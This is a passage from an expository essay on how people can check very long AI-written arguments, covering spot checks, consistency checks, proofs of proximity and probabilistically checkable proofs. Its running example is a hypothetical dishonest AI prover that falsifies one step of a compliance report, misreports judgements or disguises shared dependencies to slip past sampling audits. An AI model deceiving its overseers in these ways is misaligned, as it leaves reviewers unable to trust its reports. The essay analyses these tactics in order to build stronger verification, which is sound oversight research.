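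An error that is easy to fix can still make a theorem false. *FormaTheoria* (2026), another project to formalise group theory, found one in a textbook's statement of Dickson's theorem, which lists the possible subgroups of certain groups. The textbook divides the wrong one of two numbers by d. An expert can correct this in a moment, but someone who applied the theorem as printed could derive something false.

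Other arguments have failed because of one mistake. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. By mid-November, three of the papers without such code had been retracted because of a sign error, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the mathematics blog Xena. The classification of finite simple groups had a serious gap when mathematicians announced its completion in 1983. According to 虎嗅网, filling this gap took another 1,221 pages, which appeared only in 2004. Sampling the existing pages could not have revealed the gap directly because the missing material wasn't in them, just as sampling the compliance report cannot reveal a missing contract.

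The classification doesn't show that long arguments usually survive their errors. Mathematicians had reasons to believe the theorem beyond the text of its proof, and because it was true, a correct argument existed to replace a part that failed. An argument for a false claim can't be repaired this way. For a spot check, the important number is the fewest errors that an argument for a false claim can contain, which is one in a deductive proof. The mathematicians were also trying to avoid errors, which a dishonest prover would not be.

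### Corrupting a model's reasoning

Researchers have tested AI models' reasoning by altering steps and checking whether the answer changes. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partial solutions to grade-school maths problems and asked them to finish each one. For each kind of alteration, they used 100 problems and compared the models' accuracy on the altered and original solutions.

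| Alteration | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| A wrong calculation, such as 9 × 4 = 15 | 50–60% in small models, much less in large ones |
| Missing steps | about 10% in small models |
| A note that the problem's author believes a wrong equation | about 10% in small models |
| A correct change of units, such as minutes to seconds | over 5% even in mid-sized models |
| Extra, irrelevant steps | 0–6% |

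The larger models often reached the right answer despite a wrong calculation. In the test of 16 models described earlier, most of the written steps were unnecessary to the answer. The models' arguments might therefore have enough redundancy that a few errors would do little harm.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows why such results are hard to interpret. Garcia took worked solutions to similar problems, replaced every step in the first, middle or last third with a wrong one, and asked a model for the answer. For a small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, corrupting the last third reduced accuracy by 76 percentage points. But the solutions ended with a line such as "The answer is 24". When Garcia removed just that line, corrupting the last third reduced accuracy by only 4 points, from 96% to 92%. Most of the apparent importance of the late steps came from the line that stated the answer.

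Garcia also gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong final answer. Models with about 7 billion parameters scored at or near zero because they repeated the stated answer. Larger models did this less often. Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) followed the wrong answer 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5 (32 billion) about 1% of the time. In a separate set of 60 problems whose last steps did not state the answer, corrupting the first third of the reasoning lowered scores by 77 points.

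This may help explain why studies disagree about which errors do the most damage. Aravindan and Kejriwal cite one finding that early errors snowball and another that errors near the end are especially harmful. *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026) also reports that late errors in medical reasoning hurt more than early ones, and that changing the order of the steps hurts more than a single factual error. If the late steps state or nearly state the diagnosis, that could partly explain why errors in them hurt more.

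Suppose someone corrupts step 214 of the compliance report, asks the model for its conclusion again and gets the same "yes". The model may have worked out the answer from the contracts without using the report, copied the "yes" from a later step, or noticed the error and silently corrected it. The corrupted report doesn't support its conclusion in any of these cases. Garcia recommends also asking the question with no reasoning attached, because if the model does equally well that way, its unchanged answer isn't evidence that the reasoning is robust. This control detects the first possibility but not the other two.

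A changed answer is equally weak evidence that an argument is fragile. Some models gave wrong answers when 240 minutes was rewritten as 14,400 seconds, although the change introduces no error. These experiments measure how a model reacts to a text, but robustness depends on what the text would still establish if some of its judgements were wrong. They also report averages over many problems, whereas ε-robustness has to hold for the most damaging choice of errors.

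A more direct test is to trace how errors spread through the report's graph. If a step needs everything it cites, the failure of any one cited step can make it fail. If a step has several separate supports and needs only one, it fails only when all of them fail. Working up from the documents, the lawyer can estimate the smallest number of errors that would leave the final "yes" without support. In the compliance report, that number is one, because of steps like 214. The lawyer cannot simply accept the model's description of the graph, because a dishonest model might present two supports as separate when both depend on the same doubtful step.

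### Adding redundancy

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust. For human judgement, this could mean rephrasing a question or asking several people, then taking the majority answer. This works well against honest mistakes. If five people each misjudge a step 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only 0.9% of the time. Over 10,000 steps, the expected number of wrong judgements falls from 1,000 with one person per step to 86 with five. For a 95% chance that the majority is right on every step, the company would need 19 people per step, or 190,000 judgements.

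Against a dishonest prover, the same redundancy can make sampling less effective. Suppose the report lists five people's judgements on every step, and the conclusion requires a majority to approve each one. To hide the missing consent, the model has to misreport three judgements instead of one. But the report now contains 50,000 judgements, so the fraction that are wrong falls from 0.01% to 0.006%. With 300 random checks, the lawyer's chance of finding a wrong judgement falls from 3% to 1.8%. Adding more people doesn't solve this, because the total number of judgements always grows at least as fast as the number the model has to falsify.

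A separate argument for the conclusion is more useful, especially if it is short. Suppose every supplier has also signed a master agreement that overrides the individual contracts and limits storage to 24 months. Then the conclusion about storage time no longer depends on thousands of steps about consent forms. If the argument from the master agreement takes 20 steps, the lawyer can read all of them instead of a sample.

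#### When the errors are shared

Both kinds of redundancy depend on errors being independent. But the argument from the master agreement and the argument from the individual contracts both rely on step 213, which gives the legal limit as 24 months. If the limit is 12 months, both arguments fail.

Suppose each route has a probability r of containing an error of its own, and there is a probability c of an error that affects all of them. Then m routes all fail with probability

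c + (1 − c)rᵐ.

With r at 10% and c at 2%, a single route fails 11.8% of the time, and three routes all fail together 2.1% of the time. A hundred more routes would not bring that figure below 2%. Majority votes have the same limit. If all the readers share a mistaken belief that affects 2% of the steps, about 200 of the 10,000 judgements will be wrong however many readers there are.

A dishonest prover can also cause shared errors, because every reader sees the text it wrote. In Aravindan and Kejriwal's experiment, a sentence attributing a wrong equation to the problem's author misled some small models. The same sentence could mislead ten copies of such a model, so their agreement would be little evidence that the equation is right. Rephrasing the question helps only if someone other than the prover does it, preferably from the original documents.

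If the conclusion remains fragile, the lawyer can ask for a weaker one. After reading the steps about the law itself, the lawyer could pick 30 contracts at random and check all ten or so steps on each. If more than 10% of the contracts broke the law, the sample would include at least one that did about 96% of the time. Finding none would support the claim that at least 90% comply. That may be enough for a company deciding where to spend its legal budget, but not for one that has to certify to a regulator that every contract complies.

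## Testing how parts fit together instead of reading steps singly

A reader can sometimes find an error by comparing two parts of a report, even though neither looks wrong alone. Suppose one step says the supplier in contract 17 keeps customer records for 36 months, and another says it deletes them after 24. Before opening the contract, the lawyer knows that at least one of the steps is wrong.

Property testing is largely about choosing such comparisons well. A tester accepts objects that have the property, usually rejects those that are ε-far from having it, and may accept or reject the rest. The choice of comparisons often matters more than their number, and the standard example is testing whether a list is sorted.

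### Checking that a list is in order

In *Spot-Checkers*, Ergün, Kannan and colleagues (1999) look for a way to check a sorting program's output without reading all of it. The output might be a list of 1,000 numbers that runs from 501 to 1,000 and then from 1 to 500. At least half of the entries would have to change to put the list in order. But the only neighbours out of order are 1,000 and 1, so comparing one random pair of neighbours has a 1 in 999 chance of exposing the fault.

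Comparing entries from two random positions works about half the time on this list. It almost always fails on the list 2, 1, 4, 3, …, 1,000, 999, where each number is out of order only with the neighbor it was swapped with.

A test based on binary search works on both lists. Binary search looks up a number in a sorted list by checking the middle entry, going left if the number is smaller and right if it is larger, and repeating with the half that remains. The test picks a random entry and searches for its value as if the list were sorted. If the search doesn't arrive at that entry, the list is out of order. In the list that starts at 501, the middle entry is 1,000, so every search for a number from 1 to 500 goes left and never finds it.

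| List | Two random neighbours | Two random positions | Binary search for a random entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501 to 1,000, then 1 to 500 | 1 in 999 | 50% | 50% |
| 2, 1, 4, 3, …, 1,000, 999 | 50% | 1 in 999 | 50% |

Five binary searches read at most 50 entries and have a 97% chance of catching the error in either list. A checker who compared only neighbouring entries would need to check 950 of the 999 pairs to have nearly the same chance with the list that starts at 501.

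The binary-search test works for every list that is far from sorted, and the proof is short. Assume the numbers are all different, and call an entry good if the search for it succeeds.

1. Take two good entries, x and y, with x further left. Both searches follow the same path until they reach some entry p where they part.
2. At p, the search for x goes left or stops, and the search for y goes right or stops. So x ≤ p ≤ y, and because the numbers differ, x < y.
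3. The good entries are therefore in increasing order, and changing only the bad ones would sort the list.
4. If the list is ε-far from sorted, at least a fraction ε of its entries must be bad, so each search fails with probability at least ε.

With ε at 10%, 29 searches have a 95% chance of showing that the list is out of order. Each search reads at most 10 entries in a list of 1,000 and 20 in a list of a million. Ergün and colleagues also proved that for any test that only compares entries, the number of comparisons needed grows at least as fast as log n, so binary search is close to the best possible.

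The proof depends on order being transitive, meaning that if x comes before p and p comes before y, then x comes before y. *Sublinear Algorithms* (Raskhodnikova, 2025) gives another test that uses transitivity similarly. That test works for any property that consists of a transitive condition on pairs, provided that a partial list meeting the condition can always be completed.

Binary search could check a ranking based on judgement as well as a sorted list of numbers. Suppose the model ranks 1,000 contracts by legal risk. A lawyer picks a contract at random and uses binary search to look for it in the ranking, judging at each step which of two contracts is riskier. After 29 searches, or at most 261 judgements, the lawyer has a 95% chance of rejecting a ranking in which at least 10% of the contracts would have to move to put it in the correct order.

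This assumes that the lawyer's own judgements are transitive and correct. If the lawyer gets 2% of the comparisons wrong, even a perfect ranking would pass all 29 searches only about 1% of the time, so the lawyer would have to re-check every failure before rejecting the ranking.

### Checking a table with a billion entries

The test devised by Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld needs only three looks per run, however large the object is. It applies to a function f that turns a string of n zeros and ones into a single zero or one. With n = 30, a table of its values has over a billion entries. The function is linear if

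f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y)

for all x and y, where addition works bit by bit and 1 + 1 = 0. A linear function is always a parity check: it looks at a fixed set of positions in the string and reports whether the number of ones there is odd.

*Linearity Testing* (Minton and Moshkovitz, 2010) explains that no tester that reads only a few entries can tell whether a table is exactly linear, because it would probably miss a single changed entry. Two queries are too few even for an approximate test, because a function can be far from linear and still agree with some linear function at any two points.

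The test picks x and y at random and checks the equation above. A linear function always passes. Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues proved in *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two* that if f is δ-far from every linear function, the test rejects it with probability at least δ. If δ is 10%, 29 runs of three lookups each give at least a 95% chance of rejection, so 87 lookups are enough for the table with a billion entries.

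Minton and Moshkovitz prove a weaker bound, 2δ/9, by an argument that shows why three entries can reveal so much. If f is linear, then f(x) = f(y) + f(x + y) for every y, so each y gives a "vote" on the value at x. Let g(x) be the value with the most votes. If the test rejects less than 2/9 of the time, the winner at every x gets more than two-thirds of the votes, and g is exactly linear. The fraction of places where f and g differ is at most twice the test's rejection rate. A table that seldom fails the test is therefore close to a linear one, and anyone can recover the correct value at a damaged place by taking votes from random other places.

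A high pass rate can be misleading. Minton and Moshkovitz give an example in arithmetic modulo 9, where numbers wrap around after 8, as hours do on a clock. Their function rounds each number to the nearest multiple of 3. Two-thirds of its values would have to change to make it linear, but it passes the test seven times out of nine. It fails only when it rounds both inputs up or both down. A checker who required only 75% of runs to pass would accept it, but it passes 12 runs in a row only about 5% of the time.

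### Getting help from the prover

A property tester works alone, but an untrusted prover can reduce the work. In an interactive proof of proximity, the verifier questions the prover and reads a few places in an input too large to read in full. As in property testing, the verifier only has to reject inputs that are far from valid. *A Structural Theorem for Local Algorithms* (2020) points out that the verifier therefore learns only that the statement is close to a correct one.

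Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson (2013), in *Interactive proofs of proximity*, showed that such proofs exist for every property that many processors working in parallel can check very quickly. The proofs use roughly √n queries and roughly √n communication, which is about 32,000 of each for an input with a billion entries. They also found fairly simple properties for which any such proof with two rounds needs about √n queries and communication in total. For some problems, including deciding a majority, a tester with a prover's help needs fewer queries than any tester working alone.

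*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) applies the idea to audits of AI models. Suppose a company claims that 90% of its model's answers are acceptable, and an auditor wants to detect a shortfall of g. An auditor working alone would have to evaluate on the order of 1/g² answers. In the simplest protocol with the company as prover, the auditor picks about that many answers and the company labels them all. The auditor checks that the labels agree with the claimed 90%, then independently evaluates about 1/g answers from that set.

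This works because a company whose true rate is g below the claimed rate has to falsify roughly a fraction g of the labels to hide the gap, and a sample of about 1/g labels is likely to include a false one. Ignoring constant factors, the auditor needs 50 evaluations instead of 2,500 to detect a shortfall of two percentage points. Couteau and colleagues prove that neither party's share of the work can be much smaller.

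They also consider an auditor and a company that honestly disagree about some answers, as two lawyers might. If κ is their average disagreement, the protocol works only when the shortfall g is more than 2κ, and the auditor's work grows in proportion to g/(g − 2κ)². If they disagree outright on 2% of answers, detecting a ten-point shortfall takes nearly three times as many evaluations as it would without disagreement, and the guarantee no longer covers shortfalls of four points or less.

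Proofs of proximity assume that the whole input exists before the verifier looks at it. Chen and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when the input is a list of judgements that only the AI has, because the AI can make up whatever answer suits it when the verifier asks for a particular judgement. Their protocol therefore needs a way to hold the AI to one version of the list.

### Asking a model related questions

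Researchers began applying a similar idea to AI models' answers before the models could write 10,000-step reports. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for errors in answers that no person could grade. They asked a model related questions whose correct answers must satisfy a rule. For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If the answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong, though the rule doesn't show which.

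"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" reports a test of Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person, on 200,000 random positions without pawns. Rotating or mirroring such a board doesn't change who is winning, but it changed the program's evaluation, on a scale from −1 to 1, by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of the positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. A search that bred positions to produce large differences found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. The paper also reports that GPT-3.5-turbo, then a current model, was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail if the suspect had committed more crimes.

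*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended this to ten logical rules and gave them a common measure of inconsistency. If a model gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance, a trader could bet against both forecasts and profit whatever happens. The measure is the largest profit the trader can guarantee, so it is zero for consistent forecasts and grows smoothly as they become less consistent. Across models, results on some rules, such as those for conditional probabilities, had a correlation above 0.9 with forecasting accuracy, while results on others were only weakly related to it.

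Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve forecasts by adjusting them to obey particular rules. The adjusted forecasts did better on those rules but not on others, and they were no more accurate. A company that trained its model to pass a known set of consistency tests could get the same result, so a verifier should keep some tests secret.

More recently, in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) measured how much models' answers changed when they put an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before a question. For an arithmetic question about visitors to Buckingham Palace, the added sentence was about tourists at a castle. They collected, for each question, 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, from 16 models on six benchmarks.

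Stable answers were more likely to be correct, but the size of the difference varied widely. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a randomly chosen correct answer looked more stable than a randomly chosen incorrect one 92% of the time for simple arithmetic problems, 82% for short factual questions and only 60% for high-school statistics. Chance would give 50%. Simply asking the same question repeatedly gave 86%, 79% and 58%. Even at 92%, some wrong answers are stable enough to look right.

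### Contradictions between distant passages

Long texts give a model many chances to contradict itself. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models for 2,000 stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Another model, o4-mini, extracted passages likely to conflict, such as statements about dates or a character's appearance, and compared them in pairs. It found about one contradiction per 88,000 words in stories by GPT-5 and one per 19,000 in those by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The number of contradictions rose roughly in proportion to length. These figures exclude any contradictions that o4-mini missed.

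Random sampling is a poor way to find such contradictions. If two steps in a 10,000-step report contradict each other, a lawyer who reads 300 steps at random has a 0.09% chance of reading both. The chance of reading a single wrong step is 3%.

Narrowing down the pairs first helps more. *LegalWiz* (2025), a system for finding contradictions in legal documents, starts with a fast filter that selects pairs of related passages. A small model trained to recognise contradictions then examines these pairs and sends a large language model those it classifies as contradictory or cannot classify confidently. People check the pairs that remain. This saves them most of the reading, but they never see contradictions that the early stages miss.

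Some contradictions involve more than two passages. *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses collections of 700 memos with 2,500 statements, in which exactly 15 memos conflict with the rest. For example, one memo says that Ms. Lee teaches a course, another that she teaches on Monday morning, and a third that the course's teacher works on Friday afternoon. A model gets credit only if it names all 15 and no others.

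Pham and colleagues gave the task to GPT-5.6 Sol with various harnesses, which are programs that let a model search files, run code or call other copies of itself.

| How GPT-5.6 Sol worked | Correct | Cost per collection |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the memos directly | 44% | $1.17 |
| With RLM, which lets it call further copies of itself | 92% | $7.23 |
| With mini-swe-agent, which lets it work with files and run commands | 100% | $0.58 |

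With OpenCode, another harness that gives access to files and commands, the same model scored 10%. So the procedure mattered more than the amount of work, similarly to the sorted list. Pham and colleagues say that an efficient solver reads everything once, puts the statements in a table or graph, and uses it to check every combination. Searching separately for evidence about each suspicious claim means rereading the same memos and can miss conflicts that involve several of them.

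### Checking the arithmetic as the model writes

Equations are the easiest part of an argument to check because a program can compare their two sides without understanding the rest. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a checker that extracts equations from a model's reasoning as the model writes. If an equation contains variables, the checker substitutes sample values and compares the results. If the two sides differ, it deletes whatever the model wrote after that step, adds a note giving both values, and lets the model continue.

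They tested three models on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, with five attempts at each.

| Model | Correct without the checker | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% |

Each check took about 22–25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and the models wrote 6–7% more text. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points on answers in which the checker found an error and hardly changed on the others.

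The checker looks at each equation without reference to the problem or the earlier reasoning, so it misses errors in prose, misread questions and false premises behind correct calculations. In the compliance report, it could confirm that 36 months is 12 months more than 24, but not whether customers had agreed to the extra 12 months.

### Consistent, close to valid, and false

The theorems about sorting and linearity rely on properties, such as the transitivity of order, that arguments in ordinary language often lack. Resemblance, for example, isn't transitive. A model might treat each contract like the one before because they differ by only a few words, and end up applying the same ruling to two contracts with little in common. Every comparison of neighbours would look reasonable. Comparing randomly chosen distant contracts might expose the problem, but there is no theorem about how many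 such comparisons the lawyer would need.

The word "far" is even harder to apply to prose. The distance between two lists is the number of entries that differ, and Paleka and colleagues measure how inconsistent forecasts are by the profit a trader could make from them, but prose has no agreed measure of distance. Counting changed words doesn't work, because adding "not" can reverse an argument and rewriting every sentence can leave the argument unchanged.

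Ergün and colleagues warn that a badly chosen distance makes a test worthless. In one of their examples, a program decides whether a graph can be split into two groups, like the design described earlier. Adding a triangle of links to any graph makes it impossible to split. Every graph is therefore close to one that can't be split, and a test for that property could accept everything. They suggest choosing a distance that counts a wrong yes-or-no answer as a large error, even though it differs from the right answer by only one word.

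The compliance report shows why the fraction of steps that would have to change to make an argument valid is too weak a measure. If customers never agreed to 36 months, changing four steps would make the report a valid argument for "no": step 214, the two findings that depend on it, and the final "yes". The false report is only 0.04% away from that valid argument, so close that a tester doesn't have to reject it. The lawyer could count every report with a false "yes" as far from valid, but that wouldn't make the wrong step any easier to find. Closeness to a valid argument is enough only if the conclusion would still hold despite that many errors.

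A false report can also be consistent. If the model invents a consent clause and repeats it wherever contract 17 comes up, comparing the steps with each other won't expose the error. The linearity test has the same limit, since every linear function passes it, including one unrelated to the function the verifier needed.

Models make consistent errors even without any intent to deceive. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models each question 15 more times and looked for wrong answers that never changed. Among the Qwen and Llama models they tested, larger models made fewer inconsistent errors but no fewer consistent ones. They also tested a detection method that relies on variation between answers. For one Llama model on science questions, it ranked correct answers above inconsistent errors 88% of the time, but above consistent errors only 46% of the time,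 slightly worse than guessing.

Comparing different models can help because they often make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. But if both models are given the same report containing the invented clause, both may produce answers that rely on it.

Ergün and colleagues faced this problem even with sorting. A program that ignored its input and always returned the numbers from 1 to 1,000 would pass any test of order. Their checker therefore also picks random entries from the input and looks for them in the output. Similarly, while drawing contracts from the company's files to look for missing ones, the lawyer can also check whether the report correctly describes their clauses on storage and consent.

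## Rewriting the argument so that one error shows almost everywhere

The false compliance report differs from a valid argument for "no" in only four of its 10,000 steps, so a lawyer who checks a small sample of them will probably find nothing wrong. A probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, avoids this problem by having the prover translate its argument into a much longer text that has to follow strict rules. Any such text for a false claim breaks the rules in many places. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Combine Two ‘Beautiful’ Proof Methods* (2024) compares finding an error in an ordinary proof to finding a tiny dollop of jam by nibbling a slice of toast. The computer scientist Tom Gur says a PCP "spreads the jam uniformly over the piece of bread".

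Sums are a simple way to spread a difference. They turn a short list of zeros and ones into a longer list, with one entry for every possible selection of positions. The entry is 1 if the short list has an odd number of ones in those positions, and 0 if it has an even number.

| Positions selected | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
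| List 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two lists differ in one place out of three, but their encodings differ in four places out of eight. This encoding is called the Hadamard code, and the encodings of any two different lists of the same length differ in exactly half of their entries. We can show this by picking a position where the lists differ and pairing each selection that leaves it out with the same selection plus that position. Adding the position changes whether the encodings agree, so they disagree on exactly one selection in each pair.

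The encoding makes different arguments differ in many places, but a prover can encode a false argument as easily as a true one. The verifier must also test whether the encoded argument proves the claim.

### What the PCP theorem guarantees

Amireddy, Behera and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem*, state the theorem for a colouring puzzle. A graph is 3-colourable if each of its points can have one of three colours without any link joining two points of the same colour. The theorem asserts that there are a randomised verifier, a constant γ greater than zero and a polynomial size(n) such that, for every graph with n points:

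- If the graph is 3-colourable, there is a proof of size(n) bits that the verifier accepts with probability 1.
- If it is not, the verifier rejects every string of size(n) bits with probability at least γ.

The verifier runs in time polynomial in n. It tosses a number of coins proportional to log n and reads a constant number of bits of the proof.

An ordinary proof that a graph is 3-colourable is a list of colours, one for each node. If the graph is not 3-colourable, the best colouring may still give the same colour to both ends of only one link, which a reader who samples links will probably miss. In an encoded proof of the same false claim, at least a fraction γ of the verifier's possible checks fail, however large the graph is.

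The theorem extends beyond colouring to all of NP, the class of claims that have a reasonably short, machine-checkable proof whenever they are true. This is because a mechanical procedure can turn any such claim into a graph that is 3-colourable exactly when the claim is true.

Using few coin tosses keeps the proof short. A verifier that tosses r coins and reads q bits can look at no more than q × 2ʳ places in the proof across all possible outcomes of the tosses. If r is proportional to log n, that number is polynomial in n, and the prover can leave out the rest of the proof.

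The guarantee has two limits. First, the constant γ may be tiny. If it were 0.01%, the verifier would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of rejecting a false claim, whether there were a thousand points or a billion. Second, the verifier can skip most of the proof but must still read the whole graph, which is the claim itself.

### A complete example with quadratic equations

The simplest complete PCP proves that a system of quadratic equations has a solution in which every variable is 0 or 1. The equations use arithmetic modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0.

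We can write any step-by-step computation as a list of equations, with a variable for each intermediate result. "C is true exactly when A and B are both true" becomes c = a·b, and "D is the opposite of A" becomes d = 1 + a. A computation with 10,000 such operations becomes about 10,000 equations, and a prover that falsifies one operation violates one of them.

A small system appears in *Lecture 15*, from a complexity course at the University of Alberta:

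1. u₁u₁ + u₂u₃ = 1
2. u₁u₂ + u₂u₂ + u₃u₃ = 0
3. u₁u₁ + u₂u₂ + u₃u₃ = 1

Its only solution is u = (1, 0, 0). The values (1, 1, 0) satisfy the first two equations and violate only the third.

#### What the prover writes

The proof consists of two tables. The first, f, is the Hadamard code of the solution. For every list a of n zeros and ones, it gives

f(a) = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ.

The second, g, does the same for the n² products uᵢuⱼ. For every n × n grid b of zeros and ones, g gives the sum of the products that b selects. With three variables, f has 2³ = 8 entries and g has 2⁹ = 512.

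The left side of every equation in the system is a sum of products, so its value is a single entry in g. Adding any group of the equations together gives another equation whose left side is also a single entry in g.

#### What the verifier checks

1. **Are the tables properly encoded?** The verifier runs the linearity test from the previous section on each table, reading three entries per run.
2. **Do the tables describe the same solution?** The verifier picks two random lists, a and a′. The product f(a)·f(a′) should equal the entry of g for the grid that has a 1 in row i and column j exactly when aᵢ and a′ⱼ are both 1. If the prover has built g from something other than the products of the solution in f, this check fails at least a quarter of the time.
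3. **Does the solution satisfy the equations?** The verifier tosses a coin for each equation, adds up the equations whose coins come up heads, and looks up the left side of the total in g. It should equal the right side.

If only one equation among thousands is violated, the third check detects it half the time, because the total is wrong exactly when that equation's coin comes up heads. For the values (1, 1, 0), the total is wrong for the four of the eight possible groups that include the third equation. If several equations are violated, their errors can cancel because 1 + 1 = 0. The probability of a wrong total is still exactly 1/2, because once all the other coins have landed, the coin for any one violated equation decides whether the total is right or wrong. *The PCP Theorem in Lean*, from a project to formalise the theorem, gives the general rule that in a number system with q elements,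 a random combination hides a violation with probability at most 1/q.

A prover could damage too few entries for the linearity test to detect, but choose exactly the ones that the second and third checks need. The verifier therefore computes the entry of g for a grid z from two others, by picking a random grid y and adding the entries for y and z + y. Each of the two positions is random on its own, so the prover can't know which entries to damage.

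The total number of queries follows from the error rates. Suppose the system has no solution, and the verifier must have a 95% chance of rejecting whatever the prover writes.

| Fault in the proof | Chance that one run exposes it | Runs | Entries read |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5% of f is damaged | at least 5% | 59 | 177 |
| More than 5% of g is damaged | at least 5% | 59 | 177 |
| The tables do not match | at least 25% − 4 × 5% = 5% | 59 | 236 |
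| The solution violates an equation | at least 50% − 2 × 5% = 40% | 6 | 12 |

The subtractions allow for damage to some of the two or four entries that a run reads. Any proof for a system without a solution has at least one of these faults, so reading 602 entries is enough, even for a system with a million variables.

The drawback is that the tables are extremely long. With only 10 variables, the prover has to write 2¹⁰ + 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, although anyone could find out whether a solution exists by trying all 1,024 possible ones. With 10,000 variables, the number of entries is itself about 30 million digits long.

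The entries would also mean nothing to a lawyer. Each one records whether the sum of an arbitrary collection of products is odd or even, so a program has to check them. If the program rejects the argument, the failed test doesn't show which operation in the original was wrong.

### Making the proof shorter

Encoding with polynomials also spreads a difference across the text, and it takes far less text than the Hadamard code. Two different one-variable polynomials of degree at most d have the same value at no more than d points. To encode 1,001 numbers, the prover can work modulo the prime 100,003, find a polynomial of degree at most 1,000 that passes through all of them, and write out its values at 0 through 100,002. If even one of the 1,001 numbers changes, at least 99% of the written values change. This encoding has 100,003 entries, while a Hadamard code for 1,001 bits would have 2¹⁰⁰¹.

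However, a verifier would need to read more than 1,000 values to check that a table comes from a polynomial of degree 1,000, because any 1,001 values fit some such polynomial. PCPs therefore use polynomials in several variables, which can hold the same information at a much lower degree. Amireddy and colleagues explain that a verifier can check a colouring of n points by checking that a few tables hold low-degree polynomials and that these polynomials are zero on a certain grid. The degree and the number of variables are at most powers of log n.

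The test for low degree also needs help from the prover. For every line through the space of inputs, the prover writes down the one-variable polynomial that describes the table along that line. The verifier picks a random line and a random point on it, and checks whether the line's polynomial agrees with the table at that point. This takes two look-ups, but the one for the line is long because it includes all the polynomial's coefficients.

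Proof composition lets the verifier avoid reading long entries in full. The verifier treats "these entries would pass my check" as a small claim, and the prover supplies an encoded proof of it. This claim is so much smaller than the original that the prover can use an inefficient encoding. Some pieces in the construction by Amireddy and colleagues are only about log log n bits long. That is between four and five bits for a graph with a million points, so even an exponentially long encoding of such a piece is short.

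Composition also made the theorem hard to prove and teach. According to *Ideals, Macaulay Bases, and PCPs*, by Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, the original algebraic proofs used at least two composition steps. The proof in that paper needs only one. Their later proof, from August 2026, uses none, and its verifier and honest prover can each be written in about a page of pseudocode.

#### Amplifying the error in rounds

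Irit Dinur proved the theorem differently, using a method called gap amplification. It starts with a graph in which the best false colouring might break the rule at only one link in 10,000, and gradually increases that fraction.

In each round, the prover moves to a new graph. Each point of this graph records proposed colours for a neighbourhood of old points, and each new link checks all the old links along a short path. A path of ten links is about ten times as likely to include a violated link as a single link, provided the graph is connected well enough for the paths to spread out. The records at the points are now longer, so a composition step shortens them. This step loses some of the gain, but the fraction of violated links still at least doubles each round until it reaches a constant, while the graph grows only by a constant factor. Ten doublings would raise the fraction from one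 in 10,000 to about 10%.

Bafna, Minzer and Vyas (2024), in *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX*, trace how researchers have shortened proofs that a verifier checks by reading two symbols. These symbols may come from an alphabet larger than just 0 and 1.

| Construction | Length for a claim of size n | Chance of missing a false claim in one check |
|---|---|---|
| Polishchuk and Spielman, 1994 | slightly more than n, as n to a power just above 1 | close to 1 |
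| Dinur, 2007 | n times a power of log n | a constant below 1 |
| Moshkovitz and Raz, 2008 | n times 2 to a multiple of √(log n) | as small as desired |
| Bafna and colleagues, 2024 | n times a power of log n | any chosen constant above 0 |

An encoded proof can thus be only modestly longer than the original as n grows, but the constants can be very large. *Zero Knowledge for Free up to Linear Query Bounds* (Park and Fan, 2026) constructs proofs of similar length that also keep their contents secret, using Dinur's method to reduce the number of queries to a constant. With the constants from Dinur's analysis, that number is at least 10¹³, so reading all of a 10,000-step argument would take less work.

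### Checking a sum through questions and answers

If the prover can answer questions, it doesn't have to write out the long encoded text. The main tool for this is the sum-check protocol, which lets a verifier confirm the sum of an enormous number of terms after calculating only one value itself.

Take the polynomial

g(x, y, z) = 2x³ + xz + yz

and add up its values for all eight ways of setting x, y and z to 0 or 1. The total is 12. A prover claims to have calculated it, and the verifier wants to check without evaluating all eight terms. Both work modulo 101, so 101 counts as 0 and 102 as 1.

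1. The prover sends a polynomial in x alone, which should be the sum of g over the four settings of y and z. The honest answer is 8x³ + 2x + 1.
2. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to the claimed total. It then picks a random number from 0 to 100 for x, say 7, and works out the polynomial's value there, which is 32. The prover now has to defend a smaller claim: with x fixed at 7, the sum of g over y and z is 32.
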